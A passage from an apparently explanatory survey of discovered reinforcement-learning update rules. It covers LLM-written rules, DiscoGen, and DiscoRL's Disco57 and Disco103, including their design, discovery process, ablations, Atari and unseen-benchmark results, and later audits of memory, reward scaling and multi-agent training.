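The new rules are competitive on some tasks but score well below SAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The scores also overstate the rules' performance, because the researchers tuned each rule's constants separately for every task, including those outside the search, and reported the best checkpoint. On many tasks, performance declined after that checkpoint.

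Reading the rules also shows that they are not entirely new. The prompt had banned cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, yet CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method and trains its policy by imitation. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules recombine known mechanisms. When they set aside the ban on value functions and added a value estimate to CG-FPD's planner, peak scores fell on all three tasks tested (from 241.2 to 194.7 on LunarLander, for example) but varied less between runs.

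### Testing discovered code on hidden tasks

Reading a rule may not show whether it will work elsewhere. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen to test this. It can generate about 100 billion tasks from 14 areas of machine learning, including several in reinforcement learning. In each task, an agent based on a language model writes chosen parts of a training program, such as the loss or the optimiser. The agent can experiment on some datasets or environments, but its final code has to run on others it has not seen.

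The researchers tested three open-weight models on DiscoBench, a fixed selection of these tasks. The strongest, DeepSeek-v3.2, produced working code in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part of the program and in 40.5% when it had to write every part. No model matched the standard human-written code overall. DeepSeek-v3.2's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head results, was 98 points below that code's on the datasets the model could experiment on and 146 points below on the hidden ones. The models all date from 2025, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better.

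When agents started from the standard code instead of empty files, DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate on a subset of tasks rose from 75.4% to 92.4%, but its algorithms often stayed close to that code, as had happened with the rules that resembled PPO and Adam.

A reader could catch some of the failures. For example, agents often hard-coded the dimensions of the known datasets, so their code broke on data of a different shape. It is harder to spot a rule that runs everywhere but suits only its training tasks. DQNReg, for instance, might run in a larger lava world but perform poorly there. A reader can see the penalty per step in its formula, but still has to think of an environment where that penalty matters.

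## DiscoRL, an update rule discovered on Atari and other benchmarks

LPG's outer loop trained agents on toy problems, and the finished rule did worse than A2C on Atari. DiscoRL keeps LPG's main idea, a network that decides what the agent should predict, but its outer loop trains agents on Atari itself. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) introduced the method in *Nature*. Five of the nine researchers had also worked on LPG. The team discovered two rules and named each after the number of environments in its training set. Disco57 used 57 Atari games, and Disco103 added 46 tasks from two other benchmarks.

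### What the agent predicts

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs. The outer loop determines how three of them learn, and people determined how the other two learn.

| Output | Meaning | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | Probability of each action in state s | Meta-network |
| y(s) | 600 numbers with no preset meaning | Meta-network |
| z(s, a) | 600 numbers with no preset meaning, for each action a | Meta-network |
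| q(s, a) | Return after taking action a | Retrace, a hand-made method |
| p(s, a) | The agent's own policy in the next state | The policy it has when it gets there |

In the first of the three rooms, the robot would have one vector y and two vectors z, one for walking and one for taking the coin. Hand-designed algorithms similarly distinguish the value of a state from the value of an action. LPG's agents had only the vector for the state.

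If the robot walks on from the second room 70% of the time, its output p for walking out of the first room should also be 70%. The researchers supplied p and q so that the search could use y and z for something new rather than for these familiar predictions.

Retrace builds the target for q from the rewards and later predictions in a stretch of recorded experience. It gives less weight to whatever followed an action that the current policy has become less likely to take. The agent then represents q as probabilities over 601 bins, numbered from −300 to 300. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, gives the conversion, which for positive returns is

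f(x) = √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x

The function f maps a return of 3 to 1.003, so the target puts 99.7% of the probability on bin 1 and 0.3% on bin 2. Because f compresses large numbers, the bins cover returns up to about 59,000, and the same settings can work for games with very different scores.

### From experience to targets

The meta-network is the update rule. Like LPG, it is an LSTM that processes a stretch of experience backwards. At each step it receives the agent's outputs, the reward and a signal for the end of an episode. It produces a target policy π̂ and target vectors ŷ and ẑ. The agent then reduces the loss

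L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + D(q̂, q) + D(p̂, p)]

where each D is the KL divergence between a target and the matching output, and fixed weights on the terms are left out. To make this possible, the agent converts y and z into probabilities, so each vector of 600 numbers adds up to 1.

The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each option's score is the agent's probability minus the target probability. Suppose the robot chooses walking and the coin equally often, and the meta-network gives it a target of 80% for walking. A step of size α then raises the score for walking by 0.3α and lowers the score for the coin by the same amount. Once the robot walks 80% of the time, this target has no further effect. An ordinary policy gradient, by contrast, keeps raising an action's probability for as long as the action does better than expected.

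*disco-torch*, a community port by asystemoffields, lists the layers of Disco103, which has about 754,000 parameters. As in LPG, a small network reduces each prediction vector to a single number before it reaches the LSTM, so the rule sets a detailed target for y but receives only a summary of y as input.

The meta-network also has LPG's symmetries, so one frozen rule can train many kinds of agent. But the rule works only in environments with a fixed list of actions, which excludes most robot control.

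### Why a target can do more than a loss

Some earlier methods, such as MetaGenRL, learned a loss instead of targets. Outputting targets is more general, because it covers updates that aren't the gradient of any loss, such as ordinary temporal-difference learning.

Suppose the robot always walks, predicts 0 for the first room and 1.5 for the second, and has a discount of 0.9. The first room's target is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and the second room's target is 3. Temporal-difference learning moves the two predictions up in proportion to their errors, 1.35 and 1.5. Now put the same two errors into a loss and differentiate all of it:

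½(0.9V₂ − V₁)² + ½(3 − V₂)²

The first room's prediction moves as before. But lowering the second room's prediction towards the first room's also reduces the loss, so V₂ now moves up in proportion to 0.285 instead of 1.5. Some information therefore flows from earlier states to later ones, when it should flow from later states to earlier ones.

No other loss would fix this. For any smooth loss, V₂ must affect the update of V₁ exactly as much as V₁ affects the update of V₂, because both effects are the same mixed second derivative. In temporal-difference learning, the first effect is 0.9 and the second is zero. Programmers work around this by having the software treat part of the loss as a constant, which amounts to specifying a target.

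A loss is easy to convert into a target. The loss would change an output's logits by some small amount, and the meta-network can produce the same change by setting a target slightly different from the current output. There is also practical evidence for using targets, since FRODO did poorly on every test game when its network output a loss instead.

### A second network with a longer memory

The backward LSTM, which has 256 units, resets with each batch of experience. Disco103 also has a second LSTM, with 128 units, that runs forwards from one agent update to the next and keeps its state for the agent's whole lifetime. It takes averages over the batch as input, and its output multiplies the activity of the backward LSTM, so it can strengthen or suppress parts of the calculation.

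The same walk through the three rooms can therefore produce different targets early and late in training. The temporally aware version of LPG could also change its updates over a lifetime, but it used the time remaining until a known end as an input. Disco103 lacks this input and has to rely on how training has gone so far.

Freezing a discovered rule fixes the meta-network's weights but not its memory, which starts at zero in each new agent and changes with that agent's experience. Two agents trained by the same frozen rule can therefore end up with different update rules in practice. Luo later tested how much this memory matters by erasing it, freezing it and moving it between agents.

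### How discovery worked

Discovery started with a randomly initialised meta-network, so the agents' first updates were more or less random. The researchers ran a population of agents, 128 for Disco57 and 206 for Disco103. Each agent had its own parameters and environment, but all learned from the same meta-network.

The researchers replaced each agent with a new one after 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), which repeats the procedure on a small scale. The resets matter because the outer loop improves the rule only for the agents it has at the time. Without resets, every agent would soon be experienced, and nothing would stop the rule from getting worse at training new agents.

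At each outer step, the outer loop differentiates through the last 20 updates of each agent. It then scores the updated agents on new experience with the policy gradient

(∂θ/∂η)ᵀ E[A ∇θ log π(a|s)]

where A is the advantage. To estimate A, the researchers trained a separate value function for the outer loop, which they called a meta-value function. The agents don't use it, and the finished rule doesn't need it. A dedicated value function should also avoid the error that Bonnet and colleagues had found in outer losses that borrow the agent's own.

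A window of twenty updates is four times as long as LPG's but still a small part of a lifetime. Even if an agent used 10,000 new steps for every update, the shortest lifetime would contain 2,000 updates, and the window would cover 1% of them. The meta-value function extends the horizon within an episode by predicting rewards that haven't arrived yet, but it doesn't estimate how an update will affect learning a thousand updates later.

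### Giving every game a similar say

Atari games differ enormously in their rewards and in how quickly agents learn them, so some agents produce far larger meta-gradients than others. If the outer loop simply averaged them, a few games could dominate the rule. The researchers instead applied the Adam optimiser to each agent's meta-gradient separately and averaged the results:

η ← η + (1/n) Σ Adam(gᵢ)

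Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose that, for one meta-parameter, three agents consistently produce meta-gradients of +100, −1 and −1. Their average is about +33, so the outer loop would raise the parameter. If each agent has its own Adam optimiser, the three become roughly +1, −1 and −1, and the outer loop would lower it.

This makes discovery more stable, but it also changes what the outer loop optimises. The stated goal is average return across environments, while the resulting rule is closer to a compromise in which each agent has about equal influence, whatever the size of the gain in its own game. In the example, the first agent would have gained far more from raising the parameter than the other two would have lost. Giving agents equal influence is a design choice, and probably a desirable one when game scores have arbitrary units.

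### An outer objective with more than return in it

Return is also only one part of the outer objective. Oh and colleagues added regularisers, much as the LPG researchers had. Written as a score to maximise, the outer objective has the form

return + β₁[H(y) + H(z)] − β₂D(π, π̂)

where H is entropy and β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights. The entropy term again keeps the agent's predictions from becoming too certain. The last term penalises target policies that are far from the agent's current policy.

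Two rules could bring the half-and-half robot to the same return, one with a target of 60% for walking and the other with a target of 99%. The KL divergence from the current policy is about 0.02 for the first target and 1.6 for the second, so the first rule scores much better in the outer loop.

As with LPG, the finished rule retains the tendencies that the regularisers favoured. If researchers find that Disco57 makes cautious policy updates or keeps its predictions diffuse, they can't conclude that caution or diffuseness raises return, because the regularisers in the outer loop rewarded both.

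### Making 20 updates affordable

For the million-parameter agent in the first section, storing the parameters and optimiser state from 20 updates takes only 240 megabytes. Activations usually take more memory, but mixed-mode differentiation reduces the amount.

The backward pass starts with the vector v = ∇J(θ_K). At each earlier update, it adds −αMₖᵀv to the meta-gradient and then replaces v with v − αHₖv. As before, Hₖ is the Hessian of the agent's loss and Mₖ is the matrix of its mixed derivatives. The pass uses only the products of these matrices with v, so neither matrix has to be stored in memory.

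Standard software computes the Hessian-vector product Hv by backpropagating through the inner backward pass, which requires storing that pass's intermediate results too. But Hv is also the rate at which the gradient ∇L changes when θ moves in the direction v. Forward-mode differentiation can compute this rate alongside the gradient, without storing the inner backward pass. Both methods give the same answer because the Hessian is symmetric, so it doesn't matter whether v multiplies it from the left or the right.

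Kemaev and colleagues found that the memory saving grows with network depth. In a transformer, the standard method's working memory increases with the number of layers, while the mixed-mode version can reuse one set of buffers for all of them. For the largest models they examined, working memory fell by about 90% on graphics processors and 96% on Google's TPUs. The median time saving was smaller, at 12% per outer step.

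Those figures come from language models, so they don't show how much DiscoRL saved. On their project page, Oh and colleagues list four optimisations: mixed-mode differentiation, recursive checkpointing, lower numerical precision for part of the calculation, and moving parameters off the chips until they are needed. These don't change the meta-gradient's horizon, but they made a window of 20 updates practical for hundreds of agents that learn from images.

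### Results on Atari

The main measure is the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A score of 1 corresponds to 100% in the earlier Atari results. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that agents trained with Disco57 reached an IQM of 13.86 on the 57 Atari games. This was higher than the score of any published hand-made rule, including MuZero. Disco57 also needed less computing time than MuZero.

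The score can't be compared with the medians for STACX and its bootstrapped successor, because an IQM and a median can differ widely when a few games have huge scores. More importantly, the outer loop had discovered Disco57 on these same 57 games. The test used new agents whose networks started from scratch, but the rule had already been adjusted to help agents learn these games. Hand-made algorithms also benefit from years of tuning on Atari, so the comparison isn't unfair, but it doesn't test generalisation.

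### Results on games the rule had not seen

DiscoRL was also tested on benchmarks other than Atari. ProcGen has 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 has 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. Disco103 was trained on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
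|---|---|---|
| Atari | Seen in discovery, IQM 13.86 | Seen, about the same |
| ProcGen | Unseen, beat the published methods in the comparison | Seen, better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | Unseen, competitive | Unseen, human level |
| NetHack | Unseen, third place on a 2021 leaderboard | Unseen, better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | Unseen | Unseen, close to MuZero, the best method |

The ProcGen result is strong evidence that Disco57 generalises beyond Atari. ProcGen's screens and actions differ from Atari's, and its random levels prevent an agent from memorising a route.

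NetHack is a more demanding test. The leaderboard came from a NeurIPS competition in which the leading teams could build in their knowledge of the game, whereas the Disco57 agent had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards for intermediate steps. A high rank could also come from a large network or a long training run, so Oh and colleagues trained an IMPALA agent under the same settings. It did much worse, which suggests that Disco57's performance was due to the update rule.

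The rules also worked for agents with more parameters and more training data than those used in discovery. A failure here would not have been surprising, because Houthooft and colleagues' evolved loss failed when agents trained for longer than they had during its evolution.

All of these benchmarks are games with a fixed list of actions and a built-in score, so the results don't show how the rules would do on robots with continuous movements, or in settings where nobody can write down a reliable reward. Many of outside researchers' tests in 2026 used smaller agents and simpler tasks, and their results were more mixed.

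### What the larger training set bought

Disco103's gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are expected, because its outer loop trained on them. It also did better on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which are the useful comparisons because neither rule was trained on them. Its Atari score was no worse. Oh and colleagues conclude that discovery improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience.

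It is hard to separate those causes with only two rules, because Disco103 had more agents and more computation as well as more environments. Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPUv3 cores (about 66,000 core-hours), while Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores (about 123,000 core-hours). Some of Disco103's advantage may come from the extra computation.

The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary 200-million-step training runs on each. A person designing an algorithm by trial and error would probably use many more. Over all 57 games, discovery took 34.2 billion steps, which few groups have the compute to repeat. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) makes the weights of Disco103 and a small version of the discovery code freely available, so others can use the rule without repeating the discovery process. After 400 updates, the PyTorch port matches the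 original's perfect score on Catch, the paddle-and-pellet game that FRODO's designers had used.

Gaspard's rerun gives some idea of what the procedure can do at a much smaller scale. It used 32 small agents with lifetimes of at most a million steps, and about 225 million training steps in total. The training set was 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The discovered rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, but it scored below DQN on all six of those that people had designed. On LunarLander, for example, the average return was −185 with the untrained rule, 47 with the discovered rule and 188 with DQN.

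So the outer loop can find a working rule on a small budget, even without human-designed games, but this doesn't show that it can find a good one on that budget. Gaspard ran discovery only once and can't say whether the rule fell short because it had too little training or because the games were too similar.

### Removing parts of the method

The researchers reran the discovery process with parts of the method removed or changed, and measured each resulting rule on Atari. Three of these ablations are relevant to what the outer loop contributed.

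Discovery without the value function q produced a markedly worse rule. In principle, the meta-network could have used y or z to hold predictions of return, much as LPG had done in grid worlds. Either it didn't learn to do so, or its version was less effective than the value function people had supplied. DiscoRL's success therefore depends partly on value functions, a decades-old idea.

Removing the learned predictions y and z also lowered the score, even though the rule could still use q and p and learn how to turn them into policy updates. The learned predictions therefore add something that these familiar ones don't provide. Analysis of y and z supports this, since they carry information about large rewards and about how random the policy will soon become.

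For the third ablation, the researchers replaced the 57 Atari games with 57 grid worlds, similar to those used for LPG, and kept everything else the same. The rule discovered on the grid worlds performed much worse on Atari. Because the number of environments didn't change, this comparison isolates the effect of the kind of environment, which the LPG experiments hadn't separated from the effect of the number.

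But the test used Atari games, which favors a rule discovered on Atari. The gap could arise because complex games pose richer problems, as Oh and colleagues believe, or because the Atari rule was tested on games closer to those it was discovered on. Comparing the two rules on NetHack or Crafter would be a better way to decide. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen, which makes the first explanation plausible, but those results don't include a rule discovered in grid worlds.

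### What the search could not change

Before meta-training, the researchers chose the form of the agent's outputs, the KL divergence as the measure of distance, Retrace for training q, and the meta-network's inputs. Those inputs include the agent's predictions at later steps, which makes bootstrapping possible because a target for the current step can depend on them. The outer loop still had to learn to use the predictions that the researchers had made available.

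A commentary published in *Nature* alongside the paper attributes much of the advance to this design. A search space has to be large enough to contain new algorithms but smooth enough to search, and DiscoRL's meets both requirements better than earlier ones. However, it excludes radically different kinds of reinforcement learning. To reach those, people would first have to think of a way to enlarge the space.

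CG-FPD, one of the rules that language models wrote for Sygkounas and colleagues, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. DiscoRL's outer loop couldn't have found this rule with any amount of training, because its meta-network can only set targets for outputs the agent already has. It can't add a planner, and it can influence what experience the agent collects only through the policy.

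The commentary also criticizes the meta-gradient for improving the rule through a long series of small adjustments, each of which has to help immediately. Researchers, by contrast, pursue different ideas in parallel and sometimes make an algorithm worse before they make it better. The commentary expresses doubt that the meta-gradient can keep producing new ideas indefinitely, and suggests code-writing language models or evolutionary search as alternatives.

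Both points are fair, but the alternatives have yet to do better on this problem. CG-FPD did not consistently beat hand-made algorithms, and the rules that o3-mini wrote for Goldie and colleagues stayed close to existing ones. DiscoRL surpassed the best hand-made rules on Atari by taking small steps from a random start, within a space that people had carefully designed. It is unclear how much further the same search could go in that space, and two discovered rules aren't enough to show whether progress is slowing.

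## What the DiscoRL rules compute and how they behave in new conditions

The loss that trains a DiscoRL agent fits on one line, but a network with hundreds of thousands of weights produces most of its targets. Readers therefore can't tell from the formula what the vectors y and z predict or where the rule will stop working. Researchers have investigated both questions by intervening in frozen rules and by training new agents in conditions that weren't used during discovery.

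### What the predictions respond to

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) analyses Disco57, the rule discovered on Atari alone. The paper measures the confidence of the vector y during play, meaning how far its 600 probabilities are from being equal. Confidence often spiked shortly before a large reward in Ms. Pac-Man, and before the policy began to strongly prefer one action in Beam Rider.

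These plots are useful for forming hypotheses about what y means, but they can't confirm them. They cover a few stretches of play, and large rewards in such games tend to follow recognisable scenes, so a vector that only responded to those scenes would produce the same spikes.

In a more systematic probing experiment, the researchers recorded trained agents on 10 Atari games, then trained separate networks to predict upcoming events from the agents' outputs. Networks given the discovered predictions forecast large rewards and the policy's future entropy better than networks given the policy or the value function. Oh and colleagues conclude that the predictions "capture novel semantics".

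The experiment supports the narrower claim that y and z contain information about these events that is harder to extract from the policy or the value. This is plausible because an expected return of 1 can come from a certain reward of 1 or a 1% chance of 100, and a vector can distinguish the two. But information can be present without having any effect, as with the values for several discounts in LPG's vectors. The researchers also chose which events to look for, so if y mainly tracked something else, the probe would have missed it.

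### Whether the rule uses its own predictions

To test for bootstrapping, the researchers altered the predictions at later steps and measured how much the target for the current step changed. Disco57's targets changed, so the outer loop had learned a form of bootstrapping for quantities that the researchers had not defined.

Unlike the probe, this test is causal, but it does not show what passes from one step to the next. In Disco103, only the single-number summary of each vector that reaches the LSTM can pass between steps.

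The researchers then trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man while replacing y and z with zeros at the meta-network's input. Zeroing them only when computing the targets for y and z, which prevents those predictions from bootstrapping, lowered scores substantially. Zeroing them for the policy target as well lowered scores further. The rule therefore uses the predictions to decide which actions to reinforce, whereas an ordinary auxiliary task would only improve the agent's features.

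The meta-network had not been trained on constant zeros, so some of the damage in this test could come from unfamiliar input. The discovery runs without y and z avoid this problem because the outer loop could adapt to their absence, and these runs also produced a worse rule.

Luo found that how much these predictions matter depends on the task. In one set of runs, Disco103 trained agents with the losses for y, z and the next-step policy p switched off. On an 8 × 8 version of Catch, the final score was 0.997 without these losses and 0.998 with them, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. On a 16 × 16 version, it was 0.221 without them and 0.990 with them. The test removed p along with the discovered predictions, so it doesn't show which of them the larger grid required.

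These experiments show that y and z help to forecast some events and that performance depends on them, but none of the experiments defines y and z in the way that a GVF is defined.

### Erasing, freezing and transplanting the rule's memory

In a September 2026 audit, Luo intervened in the memory that Disco103's second LSTM carries between agent updates, but left the rule's weights unchanged and let the agent learn as usual.

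Zero-pinning erases the memory after every update, so the rule always starts from the state it would have in a new agent. Freezing lets the memory develop for a while, saves it, and restores the saved copy after every later update. Transplanting starts a new agent with the memory from another agent's training. The transplanted memory can then change normally or be held fixed.

On a 24 × 24 version of Catch, agents trained for 20,000 updates reached a final score of 0.974 with normal memory, 0.951 with the memory frozen after 400 updates, and 0.790 with the memory pinned to zero. Most of the memory's benefit thus came from what it had stored in the first 2% of training.

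### Rewards a thousand times smaller

The largest effect of the memory appeared when rewards were small. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number a leaves the best policy unchanged, because

E[Σ γᵗ a rₜ] = a E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

and whichever policy maximises one side maximises the other. In the three rooms, walking is as good a choice with rewards of 0.003 and 0.001 as with 3 and 1. If agents learn at one scale and fail at another, the cause must therefore be the way they learn, not a change in what the task asks for.

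The audit multiplied the rewards in Catch by seven factors from 0.001 to 1,000, with 12 runs per factor. The agent also keeps a second record, which consists of moving averages of the size of its advantages and prediction errors. The audit tested this record by freezing the averages at the values they had after the first update. The table gives scores for five of the seven factors.

| Reward multiplied by | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
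|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | 0.828 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Memory erased | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Moving averages held | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.419 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the normal rule works over six powers of ten and the rule without memory over three. With a pass mark of 0.9, the ranges are five and three. The lower end of the six-power range is uncertain because the score there, 0.828, has a 95% interval from 0.553 to 0.931, and a second set of 12 runs under the same conditions averaged 0.679.

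All the failures occur with small rewards, and the rule needs both records to learn from the smallest ones. A plausible explanation is that the memory gives the rule information about how large rewards are in the current lifetime. In Catch, about 99% of the variation among the memory's final states was between reward scales rather than between runs at the same scale. But when Luo looked for particular directions in the memory that affected learning, none of the eight comparisons gave a clear result. Erasing the memory causes failure at small scales, but how the rule uses its contents is unknown.

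The 601 bins in which the agent stores its value prediction probably aren't the cause either. Luo tried narrower bins and bins that didn't compress large returns. Erasing the memory ruined learning from small rewards with both, as it had with the original bins.

Even without memory, Disco103 tolerated a wider range of reward scales than the hand-made algorithm A2C. A2C learned Catch at the normal scale but scored close to zero when rewards were a thousand times larger or smaller. Adding PopArt, a hand-made method that rescales value targets, fixed A2C's problem with large rewards but not with small ones.

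The effect of memory on the range of reward scales the rule could handle differed between tasks. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, the range was three powers of ten with memory and two without. In the MinAtar version of Breakout, agents learned at all five scales tested, with or without memory. In the MinAtar version of Freeway, Disco103 lost more than 80% of its performance when rewards were ten times smaller, and without memory it barely learned even at normal scale. In the same kind of test, the learned optimiser OPEN clearly benefited from memory in only one of six comparisons.

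### Memory from another agent

The transplants test whether the memory's contents matter or only its presence. Each donor trained for 400 updates, and each recipient then trained from scratch for 2,000 updates. The table gives the recipients' scores with rewards multiplied by 0.001.

| Source of the memory | Free to change | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Donor with equally small rewards | 0.897 | 0.933 |
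| Donor with rewards a million times larger | 0.531 | 0.017 |
| Random numbers | 0.684 | 0.445 |

Recipients that started with an empty memory, as usual, scored 0.679. Memory from a donor with similar rewards may therefore have given recipients a head start, though the intervals are too wide to be sure. When held fixed, memory from a mismatched donor did more damage than random numbers, so its contents seem to have pushed the rule toward worse updates. Letting the memory change undid part of the damage, as the penalty for a mismatched donor was 0.39 larger when the memory was held fixed (interval 0.08 to 0.86).

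When the recipients' rewards were multiplied by 1,000 instead, every kind of memory gave a score above 0.99. A mismatch therefore mattered only when the rule depended on its memory.

### Changes partway through training

Reversing the sign of the reward, unlike changing its scale, changes the best policy. Luo reversed it halfway through training on Catch, and Disco103's agents eventually recovered perfect scores, although A2C's recovered faster. When the screen was mirrored instead, Disco103's agents recovered to 0.992, while A2C's reached only 0.326.

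Reversing the actions in MinAtar Breakout lowered the average final return of Disco103's agents from 12.3 to 8.8. A2C and PPO each lost only about half a point, but they ended at 5.2 and 5.3, still below Disco103.

In all three tests, freezing the rule's memory before the change made little difference. The agents must have recovered mainly by relearning their weights, which the rule could still direct with its memory frozen.

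Such tests can easily give a misleading result, as a comparison with DQN shows. After the actions in Catch were reversed, Disco103's average score over the rest of training was 0.516 higher than DQN's. But DQN's replay buffer held its last 100,000 steps, while Disco103's held only 28,672. The reversal came after 87,000 steps, so for most of the remaining 87,000, a large share of DQN's training data showed the old effects of the actions.

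DQN beat Disco103 by 0.090 when its store was the same size as Disco103's, and by 0.315 when its larger store was emptied at the moment of the change. Disco103 had seemed to adapt better because it discarded old data sooner. The comparison with equal stores is fairer, because emptying the store requires knowing when the change happens. In a second test, which moved the reward instead of reversing the actions, Disco103 led by 0.484 with DQN's original store and by 0.070 with equal stores. DQN led by 0.090 when its store was emptied.

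### Missing boundaries and distant rewards

Most of the environments used to discover Disco103 have clear episodes, so Luo also hid the signal that an episode had ended. In Catch, this reduced A2C's score from 0.996 to almost zero and left Disco103's unchanged. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.939 and DQN 0.769. On another endless task, following a moving target, DQN scored 0.964 and Disco103 0.731. Disco103 can evidently learn without episodes, but it has no general advantage on such tasks.

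Exploration was a clearer weakness. In DeepSea, an agent has to make N correct choices in a row to reach a reward of 1, and the correct choices carry small penalties that add up to 0.01. With N = 16, a random policy found the reward at least once in 32 of 100 attempts of 12,000 episodes each. Agents trained with Disco103 didn't find it in any of their 15 attempts, while agents trained with A2C found it in 5 of 15.

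Their returns suggest why. In a separate set of runs at the same depth, A2C's agents finished at about −0.005 per episode, the average return from choosing at random. Disco103's agents finished at −0.00005, so they had almost entirely stopped making the penalized choices. They had learned to avoid a loss of 0.005 and, as a result, had almost no chance of finding a reward 200 times larger. Adding an entropy bonus did not increase the depth that most agents could solve.

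All these tasks are much simpler than the games used in discovery. Luo, the study's only author, also tried the Atari game Pong, but none of the 30 runs learned to play. In a check after a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros. Since Pong is one of the games on which Disco103 was discovered, the failure probably came from a problem with the agent's network or settings. The findings about memory therefore come entirely from small environments.

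### Learning alongside a partner

During discovery, each DiscoRL agent learned in an environment with fixed rules. When an agent has a partner that is also learning, each of the partner's updates changes the agent's environment. Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 under this condition in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* and compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

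A rising team score doesn't show which of two partners improved. Let J(F, P) be the score of agent F with partner P, with 0 for the version before training and T for the version after. The gain of the team splits into three parts:

J(F_T, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀) = [J(F_T, P₀) − J(F₀, P₀)] + [J(F₀, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀)] + remainder

The first bracket is the agent's gain, measured with the untrained partner. The second is the partner's gain. The remainder is due to how well the two trained versions work together. Estimating all three requires running the four possible pairings of trained and untrained versions.

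In a task where agents must each reach a landmark, the score of a team trained with Disco103 rose by 1.066 after about 131,000 steps. But when the trained agent was paired with the untrained partner, it scored 0.119 less than before its training. All of the team's gain came from the partner's learning and the fit between the two agents. With ten unfamiliar partners, the trained agent did no better than before training.

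Agents trained with hand-designed rules can also do worse with unfamiliar partners. In a flocking task, where one agent can shelter the other from the wind, MAPPO's agents gained 1.464 with their own partners and 0.254 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents gained 1.448 with their own partners and 0.799 with unfamiliar ones.

Training eight times longer on the landmark task put Disco103 slightly ahead of MAPPO in return, by 1.829 to 1.742. But MAPPO's teams got both agents to their landmarks in 94.5% of episodes, compared with 67.7% for Disco103's. With unfamiliar partners, the rates were 95.0% and 46.1%. Agents evidently earn some return for getting close to their landmarks, so they can improve it without completing the task more often.

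### Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. Luo and Li emphasise that, when paired with unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored more than three times as much as MAPPO's. The scores before training change how this result should be interpreted.

| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| With the partner from training | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| With ten unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
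| With ten unfamiliar partners, after training | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| With scripted partners only, before training | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| With scripted partners only, after training | 47.2 | 11.5 |
| Time spent colliding or blocking, unfamiliar partners | 12.8% | 28.1% |

Agents trained with either method did worse with unfamiliar partners than untrained networks did. The scripted partners can cook well on their own, so an untrained agent probably does well with them by mostly staying out of the way. MAPPO's agents had learned a routine that worked with one partner and obstructed the others. Disco103's agents obstructed them less, but they had also learned much less about delivering soup, scoring only 2.8 with their own partner. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether Disco103's agents obstructed less because they cooperated more flexibly or because they had learned weaker habits overall.

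### Dependence on the partner's experience

A partner can learn from experience it shares with the agent or from separate experience in a parallel copy of the environment. In the flocking task, this choice made little difference to MAPPO but a large one to Disco103. As the researchers strengthened the sheltering effect from zero to 1.5 times its normal level, Disco103's average score during training stayed near 0.3 with shared experience but fell from −0.17 to −0.49 with separate experience.

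Luo and Li describe this as a law of physical coupling. The trend is consistent across all 12 sets of runs, but more than half of the final gap existed without sheltering, so the physical link between the agents can't fully explain the gap. MAPPO also scored higher than Disco103 at every level.

The discovered predictions may contribute to the difficulty. Luo and Li report that the agent's prediction vector stayed close to uniform throughout training with a partner, which they attribute to the partner's constant changes. However, DiscoRL's outer objective rewarded diffuse predictions, so near-uniform vectors might appear without a partner too. The reported entropy, 8.485 nats, also exceeds ln 600 ≈ 6.40, the maximum for a single distribution over 600 options, so it is unclear what the figure measures. Switching off the auxiliary losses made the policy less random and its gradients larger,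 which suggests that training the predictions had a stabilising effect even if they carried little information.

A more basic limitation is that the rules were discovered in single-agent games. When an agent has a learning partner, its update changes the experience the partner learns from, and so the partner's next policy. Nothing in single-agent discovery favored rules that account for this. Luo and Li tried to adapt Disco103 by continuing its meta-training with a partner. In Overcooked, the best adapted version raised agents' scores with unfamiliar partners by 0.21, compared with 0.38 for the original rule, and both intervals include zero. They also adapted 48 rules over several lifetimes each, which changed the rules' weights considerably, but how well those rules train larger teams hasn't been tested.

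The study included more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs, so its main limits are in its design. Disco103 and MAPPO differed in their networks and use of old data as well as their update rules, and all the unfamiliar partners were programs.

### A rule discovered among other learners

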